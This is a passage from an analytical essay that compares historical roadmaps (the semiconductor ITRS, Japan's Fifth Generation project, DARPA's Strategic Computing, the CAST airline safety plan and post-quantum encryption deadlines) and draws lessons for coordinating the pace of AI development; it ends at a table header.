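**Node names.** The 1994 roadmap defined a node by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next in the chip's most tightly packed layer. Chipmakers later chose names that suited their marketing. Gargini wrote in 2023 that the most advanced chips were at about 12 nanometres by the original definition, while companies were selling "5 nm" and "3 nm" technology. A real 3 nm half-pitch would be a quarter of the 12 nm one, so 16 times as many features would fit in the same area. The ITRS kept the original definition, so its tables remained useful for comparing real dimensions. The companies that endorsed the roadmap ignored the definition in their advertising, and the committee could not stop them.

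### Why the roadmap ended

The 2001 edition warned that conventional shrinking would end by 2016. Chipmakers got somewhat further by changing the transistor's materials and shape. The last edition, published in July 2016, forecast that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense after 2021, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that climateerinvest reposted in *Moore's Law* (2016). Manufacturers would then have to stack transistors to fit more in.

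By this time few companies could afford the newest factories, which cost about $14 billion in 2015. Khan cites a VLSI Research count in which leading-edge manufacturers fell from 29 in 2001 to eight in 2015. HEXUS, citing IEEE Spectrum, gives 19 in 2001 and four in 2016: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for other companies. The two counts evidently define the leading edge differently, but in both, most of the manufacturers the roadmap originally served were no longer at the leading edge.

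The remaining companies had less use for a public plan. In the early 1990s, suppliers had struggled to find out what dozens of chipmakers needed, but a supplier with four large customers could ask each of them privately. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML, the leading developer of extreme-ultraviolet machines, to concentrate their research there. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, observed in 2016 that each leading company had a secret internal roadmap and little reason to compare it with its competitors' roadmaps.

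Sematech and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research for the industry, stopped supporting the ITRS after the 2013 edition. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited waning participation and other research plans when it withdrew after the 2015 edition, published in 2016. The analyst Dan Hutcheson called the change "a major disruption, or earthquake". Gargini describes it more calmly, saying that by 2011 the main technical problems had solutions and companies that designed whole products, such as Apple, were starting to set the industry's direction, so some people felt the old roadmap had served its purpose.

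Khan is more worried about the loss of shared research. The roadmap had clearly influenced what universities studied. The Semiconductor Research Corporation had reorganised its programmes to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and academics cited the roadmap when applying for grants. The roadmap also drew academics towards the industry's short-term problems. From 2001 the ITRS included a chapter on possible replacements for the silicon transistor, and the 2003 edition concluded that none was viable. Six American chipmakers responded in 2005 with a joint programme to find one that was. They and the government together spent about $20 million a year on it, a tenth of Sematech's early budget. The chapter covered more than 20 candidates over the years, but no replacement had emerged by the end of 2017.

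The roadmap's warning therefore led to action, but on a small scale, and the companies best able to expand it were increasingly paying for research they could direct themselves. Chips continued to improve after 2016, which suggests that a few large manufacturers could coordinate the next generation without a public roadmap. But this is weak evidence about longer-term research, because that research can take more than ten years to reach a factory.

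### The successor

In May 2016 the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, announced the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Gargini took charge, and many members of the old working groups stayed on. The first edition, published in 2017, covered whole computing systems as well as the chips inside them.

The successor roadmap has a much weaker claim to represent manufacturers. The IEEE and two research-roadmapping groups from Japan and Europe replaced the five industry associations as sponsors. The committee that oversaw the 2023 edition had members for Europe, Japan and the United States but none for Korea or Taiwan, where Samsung and TSMC are based. Gargini cites more than a million visits to the roadmap's web pages in 2022 as evidence that the industry pays attention to it. The visits show that people find it useful as a reference, but they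 don't commit any company to meeting its dates.

### The calls to slow down

Long before the roadmap ended, the two-year cycle had become so expensive that, according to Flamm, there were "repeated calls" to slow it and improve profits. The 2001 edition scheduled a return to a three-year cycle after 2004, but Kyu's list of microprocessor launches shows that this did not happen.

| Node | Date in the 2001 roadmap | Microprocessor launch |
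|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | May 2004 |
| 65 nm | 2007 | January 2006 |
| 45 nm | 2010 | November 2008 |
| 32 nm | 2013 | March 2010 |
| 22 nm | 2016 | April 2012 |

The roadmap allowed 12 years for the four steps from 90 to 22 nanometres, but processor makers took eight. Commercial node names had drifted from the official definition, so the table is better evidence of how often companies introduced new technology than of how small they made chip features. Companies slowed down only when the technology became too difficult. The next node, 14 nanometres, took about three years, and Intel then postponed its 10-nanometre chips from 2016 to 2017, MIT Technology Review reported.

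Slowing down was risky for any company whose rivals might keep going, and the risk grew with the number of rivals. Suppose a company saves 1 by waiting but loses 10 if any competitor moves ahead, and each competitor is 95% likely to wait, independently of the others. With seven competitors, the chance that at least one moves ahead is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, so the expected loss is about 3, three times the saving. With three, the chance is about 14% and the expected loss is about 1.4, still more than the saving. Waiting is worthwhile only with one or two competitors. With two, the chance is just under 10% and the expected loss is about 0.98. If a company would gain more by moving ahead alone than it would save by waiting, it would move ahead even if it were certain that everyone else would wait.

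Companies kept to the two-year cycle that the roadmap adopted in 1997, but moved faster than the three-year cycle in later editions. They followed the roadmap's dates only when competition already rewarded that pace. This is discouraging for any plan to slow AI development by publishing a slower schedule and relying on developers to keep to it.

But the chip industry never tried an enforced slowdown. Flamm does not say who made the calls, and the roadmap's organisers said companies were free to miss its targets. They would have had trouble enforcing a slowdown, because the antitrust exemption for joint research would not clearly have covered an agreement to delay better products to raise profits. The faster cycle also gave customers cheaper and better chips, so governments had little reason to help companies slow down. If fast AI development endangers the public, governments have a reason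 to permit an agreement to slow down and penalise those who break it, as some current pacing proposals recommend.

Cheating would have been easier to detect in the chip industry than in AI development. A chip company profits from a new node by selling chips made with it, and a competitor can buy one and examine it under a microscope. An AI developer can train a stronger model and use it for its own research without releasing it, so inspectors would need access to the company or its data centres.

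A slower chip cycle is also simpler than a safety pause. With a three-year cycle, everyone knows when to introduce the next node, whatever happens in the meantime. Developers who slow down so that safety research can catch up also have to agree on what results would allow them to continue and who decides whether they have achieved those results.

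## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American reply

The chip industry could correct its roadmap targets every year or two. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) took a bigger risk in 1982, when it began a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer and chose both the hardware design and the style of programming at the start. Its engineers largely met their speed targets, but few people wanted the machines. The plan also alarmed foreign governments, and the United States replied with its own plan for artificial intelligence, with target dates.

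### Computers for logical reasoning

MITI started planning in 1979 and presented its ideas to Japanese and foreign specialists in 1981. The planners counted four earlier generations of computers, beginning with vacuum tubes, and wanted the fifth to reason with knowledge as well as calculate. A user would describe a problem, and the computer would work out how to solve it. MITI also wanted to answer the accusation that Japan exploited foreign research without contributing any of its own, so it promised to share the results internationally.

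The planners based the whole project on logic programming. Programmers ordinarily list the steps the computer should take, but in a logic program they state facts and rules and then ask a question. Given that Aiko is Kenji's parent, that Kenji is Yumi's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out who Yumi's grandparent is. Each application of a rule is a logical inference, and the engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second.

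Logic programming also seemed to suit parallel computing, because many processors could try different rules at the same time. The Japanese planners wanted a machine with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second. American planners put the speed of existing logic machines in 1983 at 10,000 inferences per second, Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing*. To reach even the bottom of the Japanese range, each of the 1,000 processors would have to make 100,000 inferences per second, ten times the speed of a whole 1983 machine, without losing any time waiting for the others.

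MITI and Japan's computer companies set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi and other firms lent it researchers. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). After an initial stage up to 1984, the engineers built small and medium-sized subsystems from 1985 to 1988 and a full prototype from 1989 to 1992, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history.

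### Fast machines with few users

By 1992 the largest prototypes had roughly reached the lower end of the speed range. But Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* says the first Fifth Generation machine could not outperform a single Intel processor, which was the best-selling product on the market and already familiar to engineers. Both statements can be true, because inferences per second measure only how fast a machine runs logic programs, and most customers needed to run other kinds of programs.

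Parallel machines also had a more general problem. Suppose 5% of a program consists of steps that have to follow one another. However many processors share the rest, that 5% takes as long as before, so 1,000 processors speed up the program by a factor of only

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 20.

If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, a program can run 20 times faster on a single new processor after about six and a half years, without being rewritten. A special machine therefore had to stay far ahead of cheap processors that companies were constantly improving for a much larger market.

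A June 1992 New York Times story, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had failed to produce technology the Japanese computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper contrasted this with the fear the project had caused in the United States ten years earlier. MITI had always promised to share its results, so the offer is weak evidence of failure. The industry's lack of interest is stronger evidence, because the same companies had supplied the researchers. KubeDojo reports that ICOT then spent two more years moving its programming language to ordinary computers and closed in March 1995.

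In 1982 special hardware was a reasonable bet, since ordinary processors were slow. MITI's mistake was to stick with that bet for ten years. The sort of roadmap that Garcia and Bray recommend would have started from the need, such as a computer that can answer questions from a large store of knowledge, and left the hardware open. The ends of the first two stages, in 1984 and 1988, were natural times to compare the special machines with the cheap ones on sale. But the main target was a number of inferences per second, which engineers could reach without making that comparison. The New York Times observed that Japan's ability to pursue a distant goal patiently, usually an advantage, had become a liability.

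Fuchi complained that critics had first called the project reckless and now attacked it for missing its grand goals. Its defenders judge it as basic research. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that the project's most important achievement was to spread new knowledge beyond its own members. Japanese researchers rarely changed jobs, so a temporary institute staffed by researchers on loan from their employers was an effective way to bring them together. Combining the companies' different strengths may have mattered less than it had in Japan's earlier chip consortium. Odagiri and colleagues still doubted that the project was a model for later ones.

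The value of the training depends on whom one counts as trained. The New York Times credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science, while Ishikawa counts only about 100 people employed on it. At $417 million, the project would be a very expensive way to train 100 people, though the money also paid for machines, software and research on parallel programming. The spending is much easier to justify if the project trained thousands.

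Philip Treleaven of University College London evaluated the project for ICOT. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* called its plan a "Road Map" that was still relevant in 1992. He thought the most valuable part was how the Japanese made the plan. They gathered their leading experts, collected information from around the world, built a consensus and distributed the result to industry. Treleaven had worked briefly at ICOT and was hardly a detached judge, but his point resembles the case for the chip roadmap, whose meetings may have been more useful than its published dates. But a good process for building consensus can also commit many companies to the same mistake.

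### How Japan's plan helped to fund its rivals

In the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was presenting its ideas, Robert Kahn proposed a large increase in American computer research. Kahn ran the computing office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Roland and Shiman, whose history DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, call the timing a coincidence. Kahn thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and that universities had been short of money for years, but a Japanese threat was easier to explain to Congress. In his first full draft, in September 1982, he requested $648–730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He warned that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on one kind of AI technology.

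Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat, later telling Roland and Shiman, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." Congress had already heard a similar warning from Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher long funded by DARPA, who published a book on the Japanese project with Pamela McCorduck in 1983. When DARPA asked for $50 million for the first year of its Strategic Computing Initiative, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee advised it to spend substantially more. Congress approved the programme that December.

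American fear of the project was out of proportion to its budget. By Ishikawa's figures, Japan spent about $42 million a year on the entire project, less than DARPA requested for the first year of the American programme. The American programme eventually cost just over $1 billion, about 2.4 times as much as the Japanese one.

Even without Japan, Kahn would probably have sought more money, and the Reagan administration was already increasing defence spending. By May 1983 Kahn had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat in his draft. The Japanese plan therefore probably had more effect on how quickly and generously Congress funded research than on what DARPA studied.

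American companies also responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which opened in 1983 with 19 members and invested $300 million over the next eight years. Japan had invited Britain to join its project, and a British government mission attended the 1981 conference, but in 1984 Britain started its own programme, Alvey. The European Commission launched a much larger one, ESPRIT, the same year. Treleaven attributes both programmes to the 1981 conference, where government delegations concluded that Japan had a better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers. The Europeans copied Japan's method, and joint research between companies and universities became their standard way of spending public research money.

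MITI hoped to put Japan ahead, but its publicity gave research agencies abroad an argument for larger budgets. The argument worked even though the experts making it didn't believe Japan was winning. Any government that publishes a date for leading the world in AI, as China's did in 2017, also risks prompting its rivals to spend more. In Japan's case, the foreign programmes did little direct harm. Cheap general-purpose processors overtook its machines, and the American programme missed its own main goals.

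### DARPA's dated goals for machine intelligence

DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. The agency built the research around three military applications, one for each service, and expected their requirements to drive advances in the technology. The Army would get a reconnaissance vehicle that could drive itself up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" that could talk with the pilot, monitor the aircraft, warn of faults and advise on tactics. The Navy would get a battle management system to estimate an enemy fleet's intentions, simulate possible responses and explain their merits to the commander.

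These applications needed software that could see and understand speech. DARPA set dated goals for both, by US fiscal year.

| Year | Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise |
| 1989 | – | 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise |
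| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | – |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 10,000 words from any speaker, in moderate noise |

The vehicle was ambitious because it needed far more computing power than existing computers could provide. DARPA described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to process even that simple corridor 15,000 times faster. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system needed 10–100 billion instructions per second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30–40 million. Elsewhere in the plan, it estimated that its long-range vision goals would require a trillion operations per second. The computers also had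 to fit in the vehicle and use less than a kilowatt.

Kahn had not wanted to promise particular applications. He thought asking researchers what they would discover was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe the American West before they set out. Cooper replied, in effect, that Congress would not pay hundreds of millions of dollars without a list of results and dates. Kahn gave in and asked computer scientists around the country to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Most of them already belonged to the community that DARPA funded and were helping to win new money, so they had reason to promise a lot.

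The applications also depended on technology that did not exist yet. Designers who waited for the new computers and vision software would miss their deadlines, but using existing equipment would make the work an ordinary engineering project that did little to advance the research. If a vehicle needed a new computer, vision program and navigation program, for example, and each independently had a 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three would do so was 0.7³, or about 34%. Roland and Shiman criticise the plan for including almost nothing about how managers would coordinate the pieces.

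Two members of a Defense Science Board panel raised further doubts in December 1984. Robert Everett, who ran the military research organisation Mitre, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that young scientists would waste years on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended developing powerful microcomputers, which commercial firms were already improving. Commercial computers later outperformed the Japanese machines, and Brooks's recommendation shows that an expert could already see this alternative at the end of MITI's first stage. The panel still supported DARPA's plan and put Brooks's proposal in an appendix.

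Some computer scientists objected to the goals themselves. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argued that the reconnaissance vehicle would soon become a robot tank, and asked how a machine would recognise friendly troops or children in its path. Severo Ornstein, a member of the group, and the AI researcher Terry Winograd warned that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. The critics had little success in stopping the programme, and according to Roland and Shiman, their opposition improved its standing in the Pentagon.

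### How DARPA dropped the goals

By the late 1980s it was clear that DARPA would not achieve machine intelligence on schedule. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, worked well for military planning, including naval battle management, but computer vision fell far behind. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of self-driving vehicles called NavLabs that were much better than anything available in 1983, but Roland and Shiman wrote in 2002 that none of them could do what DARPA had promised for its vehicle. The writer Gwern, reviewing their history in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of the goals were premature and ran into bottlenecks that the programme could not overcome.

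DARPA moved its effort into "high performance computing", mainly very fast numerical calculation for science, without publicly abandoning its plan. Stephen Squires, who rose from programme manager to run the computing office, had found that parallel machines were improving quickly and concentrated on reaching a trillion operations per second. Funding continued under the Strategic Computing heading even as the original aims disappeared. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not demand an explanation.

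The change of direction probably put the money to good technical use. Parallel computing advanced, speech researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found commercial partners, and some of the best results came from applications that DARPA added later. One was DART, a program that planned how to load and move military supplies. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War was worth all the programme's spending on AI. They give no calculation, so the claim is hard to assess, but DART does show the advantage of being able to add goals after the original plan is set.

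DARPA avoided MITI's mistake of staying on one technical route, but it changed course without publicly explaining which milestones it had missed and why. The dates in its plan had helped it win funding, but after that they could no longer be used to hold the agency to its promises. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a formal review at the end of any project on this scale. They had to file a freedom of information request to learn what DARPA's project had cost.

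## The plan to cut deaths in American air travel

In 1997 American regulators, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions adopted the goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years. They worked through a voluntary group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Unlike DARPA, they were still tracking their progress toward the target at the deadline, and by most counts they roughly met it. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from the plan.

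### A target after thirteen crashes

Thirteen major fatal accidents on US airlines killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. Robert Matthews, a safety analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who took part in CAST, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the crashes had caused a crisis of public confidence. In February 1997 a White House commission proposed the 80% target and said the FAA, which regulates air travel, should draw up a plan with the industry.

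GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, notes that the FAA, the industry and Congress had made over a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s, while the accident rate stayed about the same. Officials told the auditors that earlier efforts had usually failed when one group did not coordinate with the others. A new warning device, for example, does little good until the FAA has approved it, manufacturers have installed it and airlines have trained pilots to use it. Chipmakers had a similar problem with their suppliers.

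Each CAST member therefore sent senior officials who could commit their organisation to specific actions. They could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on a member's sensitive data without permission. CAST had no legal power over its members, but members expected each other to support the measures they had agreed on.

### How CAST chose its measures

The planners listed the accidents from 1987 to 1996 that killed people or destroyed aircraft, and sorted them by type. They began with three types: flying a working aircraft into the ground, losing control in flight, and crashing during approach or landing. For each type, a team of specialists reconstructed a set of accidents event by event. Each team identified what had gone wrong, proposed measures that might have prevented it, and scored each measure for effectiveness.

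A second team then considered whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, practical in daily operations, achievable in time without lengthy rule-making, and acceptable to the public. The first two analysis teams to finish, which studied crashes where planes were flown into the ground and landing accidents, had proposed 298 measures between them. The second team dropped the weak ones and merged others, leaving 13 projects. Each had a written plan that set out who would do what, by when and at what cost.

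A permanent third team ranked the projects, tracked them and estimated how much risk remained. It used a measure called fatality risk, which counts deaths in full planeloads. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1:

fatality risk = sum of the shares of people on board who died ÷ number of flights

ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of slides on the United Nations aviation agency's website, uses this method to convert 77 accidents on American airlines in 1987–2000 into the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads of deaths. The airlines made about 118 million flights in those years, so the chance of dying on a random flight was about 1 in 2.7 million. Loss of control in flight accounted for 26.4 of the planeloads and flying into the ground for 8.5.

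Suppose a warning device would have removed 95% of the risk from flying into the ground. It would have saved 8.1 planeloads, or about 18% of the total. Suppose extra pilot training would have prevented half of the same accidents. The training would have saved 4.3 planeloads by itself, but only about 0.2 once every cockpit had the device, because only 0.4 would have been left to save. The planners therefore had to judge each new measure against the risk that remained after the earlier ones.

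Matthews reports that the plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. CAST estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that the plan would reduce this to $32, saving over $670 million a year. These savings depend on CAST's own model, but even a tenth of them would have covered the plan's cost over the 13 years.

The auditors found the process reasonable but the follow-up weak. In 2000, CAST's progress reports did not list interim milestones or name the people responsible. Five teams in the wider government programme had started putting measures into effect, but only one had a way to tell whether they worked. The teams had also started with well-studied problems, so work on loss of control, the leading cause of deaths, did not begin until September 1999. By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

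### Terrain warnings, from crash to cockpit

Since 1974 the FAA had required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, but it could not detect terrain ahead. On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Its device gave the warning too late, and 159 people died. Ten months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates air accidents, wrote to the FAA. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) urged the FAA to study a newer device and require it if it worked. The newer device compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it can warn the crew much earlier.

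The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) reports that two government studies of accidents from 1985 to 1995 found that the new device could have prevented 95–100% of those accidents. The FAA proposed a rule in August 1998, three months before CAST received its own team's analysis. The Controlled Flight Into Terrain Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) then set the schedule. The FAA would write the rule and a technical standard, manufacturers would equip new aircraft by early 2001, and airlines would refit existing aircraft by early 2005. The total cost would be about $328 million.

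The main airlines had already started fitting the device voluntarily, and GAO found it on about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999. The FAA still needed a rule to cover operators who objected. Federal Express wanted an exemption for cargo planes, and a business aviation association wanted one for corporate flights. The FAA refused both, although it exempted flights for parachuting, crop spraying and firefighting. It issued the rule in March 2000 and set the final deadline for March 2005, both in the quarters CAST had scheduled.

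In the FAA's final report to CAST, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, Potter (2006) found that no American aeroplane with TAWS had flown into terrain. This is unlikely to be luck. American airlines had nine fatal accidents of this type in 1987–2000, and at that rate they would have had nearly four more in the next six years. If such accidents happen at random, the chance of having none is about 2%.

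The device almost certainly worked, but its success is weaker evidence that the plan did, because the invention, the investigators' recommendation, the proposed rule and the airlines' first installations all came before CAST published its schedule. CAST gave each organisation a task and a date, and later helped to fix a fault. Pilots had reported false alerts and were starting to take the warnings less seriously. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that analysts used shared flight data to find the causes, and that false alerts fell after CAST adopted two remedies.

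### What the 83% measures

The figure usually cited for the success of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, which the FAA gives without showing the calculation. CAST's slides from 2008 give a similar figure, an 82% fall in the fatal accident rate between 1996 and 2007. This compares the average rate per flight over 1992–1996 with the average over 2003–2007. Averages are necessary because a single crash can dominate a year's rate.

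Other figures measure different things. The 73% in Matthews's article is CAST's estimate of how much of the 1987–2000 risk its measures should have removed. Arkansas Online (2007) reported a 65% fall in fatal crashes over a decade. Fatality risk excludes hijackings and sabotage.

The high starting point somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Deaths averaged about 336 a year from July 1994 to January 1997, nearly twice the 1988–1997 average, so some improvement was likely even without any action. But the improvement lasted. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, with deaths equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads. That is 0.6 planeloads a year, 81% fewer than the 3.1 a year in 1987–2000. The number of accidents per year only halved, so most of the gain came from accidents killing a smaller share of the people on board.

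### How much the plan contributed

How much credit CAST deserves depends partly on what would have happened without it, and the sources disagree about the earlier trend. The auditors found that the fatal accident rate for large American airlines had been fairly steady for three decades. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports a study in which the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight fell by about half in every decade for five decades. On that trend, half the risk would have remained after ten years without CAST. The 83% fall left 17%, about a third of that. CAST can therefore be credited with at most part of the difference, because other things changed too.

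The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. In 2008 CAST projected that its 70 measures would reduce the risk by 74% by 2020. The accident rate had already fallen further than that by 2007, with 23 measures unfinished, so either other changes were helping or airlines had been lucky.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns loss of control, which made up 60% of the old risk. Eliminating every other kind of accident would have reduced the total by only 40%, so for it to fall by 83%, loss-of-control deaths had to fall by more than 70%. Yet CAST accepted its analysis of these accidents only in December 2000, and the design changes it chose applied to new aeroplane designs, which would have carried few passengers by 2008. Any large effect had to come from training and cockpit procedures, which are much harder to evaluate than a warning device.

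The FAA set up a similar joint effort for private flying, which offers a rough comparison. Its teams put great weight on limiting cost and avoiding new regulations, and mostly chose training. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that private flying's fatal accident rate has not improved significantly for over a decade. Private pilots differ from airline crews in many ways, so this doesn't prove that compulsory measures explain the airlines' greater improvement, but it does suggest that accident analysis and cooperation alone are not enough. CAST probably helped airlines adopt good measures sooner and more consistently, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the rules and newer aircraft.

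### The 2025 goal and the Washington collision

CAST's next goal was to halve the risk between 2010 and 2025, from one chance of dying in 113 million flights to one in 225 million, according to FlightGlobal. At roughly 10 million airline flights a year, that target equals one full planeload of deaths about every 22 years. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Averaged over five years, this collision alone puts the risk at one in 50 million, more than four times the goal.

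The starting figure is puzzling, however, because an 83% fall from the 1987–2000 level would give a risk of about 1 in 16 million, not 1 in 113 million. Half of that 1 in 16 million risk would still allow a full planeload of deaths about every three years, so a single collision could not show that the effort had failed. CAST missed the target it announced, but whether the risk halved depends on the actual risk in 2010.

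The collision also exposed a weakness in ranking dangers by past deaths. Midair collisions had accounted for less than 3% of the fatality risk in 1987–2000. The auditors had warned in 2000 that past accidents might not predict future ones, and CAST increasingly used data from ordinary flights. Such data existed for the Washington airport, where airliners and helicopters had more than 15,000 near misses from October 2021 to December 2024, according to *Flying*. But Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the investigators' board that the data-sharing programme CAST relies on had produced conflicting estimates of close encounters there.

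### Why a voluntary plan could work

Airliner crashes are public, and investigators can usually reconstruct them, so CAST's members could start from an agreed list of failures. Frontier AI has no full equivalent, because a developer may be the only one to see its model misbehave, and outsiders often can't trace a harm to a particular model.

**Independent investigators.** The safety board can criticise the regulator as well as the industry. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* blames the FAA for putting a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and for failing to act on earlier warnings. But the board can only recommend changes. The auditors found in an earlier review that the FAA had fully carried out just 64% of 256 safety recommendations from outside bodies. No independent agency is responsible for investigating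 every serious failure of a frontier AI model and publishing the cause.

**Confidential reporting.** Pilots, mechanics and controllers can report honest mistakes without punishment, though the FAA still acts against reckless behaviour. In 2017 a crew reported landing on a taxiway, and the FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. By 2018 airlines that made 99% of American commercial flights were contributing to the shared database. But confidentiality also keeps outsiders from checking whether anyone acts on the data. After the Washington collision, NTSB (2026) called for a public database of close encounters. AI developers exchange some safety information, but they have no protected reporting system that covers nearly all frontier models.

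The FAA could turn an agreed measure into law, as it did with terrain warnings and with engine inspections that covered more than 90% of American airlines' jet engines. Its inspectors can also increase surveillance of an airline that fails to assess a risk CAST has identified. Frontier AI has at most a partial equivalent. Some governments impose duties on developers, but many safeguards in the United States still depend on companies' voluntary promises.

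A crash can make passengers afraid to fly with any airline, and the industry expected traffic to grow so much that an unchanged accident rate would mean more crashes every year. Airlines therefore had good reason to help their competitors become safer. An AI disaster could likewise turn the public against every developer, but a developer can gain far more by getting ahead of its rivals than an airline can by going without a warning device.

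## Deadlines for replacing encryption before quantum computers break it

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects banking, private messages and government records. Nobody is known to have built one, and forecasts of when it will happen vary widely, but governments and technology companies have already set dates for replacing the vulnerable encryption. Unlike airline safety planners, who could rank dangers by counting past deaths, they have to act before the first quantum attack, because starting to replace encryption after it would be too late.

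### What a quantum computer would break

Before a browser and a bank's server can exchange encrypted messages, they have to agree on a secret key, even though somebody may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the primes. A small product such as 3,233 (53 × 61) is easy to factor, so it gives no protection. The products in real use have 600 digits or more, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor them in a useful time.

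A quantum computer uses qubits instead of ordinary bits, which makes a few kinds of calculation much faster. The mathematician Peter Shor found that one of them is factoring, which would break RSA encryption. His method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA, but it needs a much larger and more reliable machine than any known today. Most industry experts expect such a machine eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. A government that built one to read other countries' messages would have good reason to hide it.

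Public-key cryptography is used for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. Replacing key establishment is more urgent because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists. Signatures can usually wait longer because nobody can use such a computer to forge them until it exists.

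### Mosca's rule

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the planning problem to a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years the data has to stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone has the machine. There is trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital has to keep each record secret for 15 years and needs 10 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 20 years away. Records sent between years 5 and 10 are at risk, even though the hospital will finish ten years before the computer arrives, because an attacker can store them and decrypt them later. For example, a record sent in year 9 has to stay secret until year 24, but the attacker can read it in year 20. Records sent before year 5 will no longer need protection by then. That leaves five years of vulnerable records,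 or 15 + 10 − 20. If the hospital finishes in five years instead, none will be at risk. But if its records have to stay secret for 25 years, even those it sends today are at risk, and a faster replacement can only reduce how many are exposed.

For most signatures, *x* is zero, so they are at risk only if *y* > *z*. An exception is equipment, such as some satellites, that checks its software updates with a key nobody can change. For such equipment, the remaining service life replaces *x*.

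The US government's main deadlines are the end of 2030 for protecting its most important systems against attackers who record encrypted data to decrypt later, and 2035 for finishing the rest. The table shows how long data sent just before each deadline would stay secret. The first row uses a warning from Microsoft and others that a quantum computer able to break today's encryption could arrive within five years, as reported in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). The other rows use some experts' estimate of 10 to 20 years, which GAO cites.

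| Machine arrives at the end of | Data sent just before the end of 2030 | Data sent just before the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
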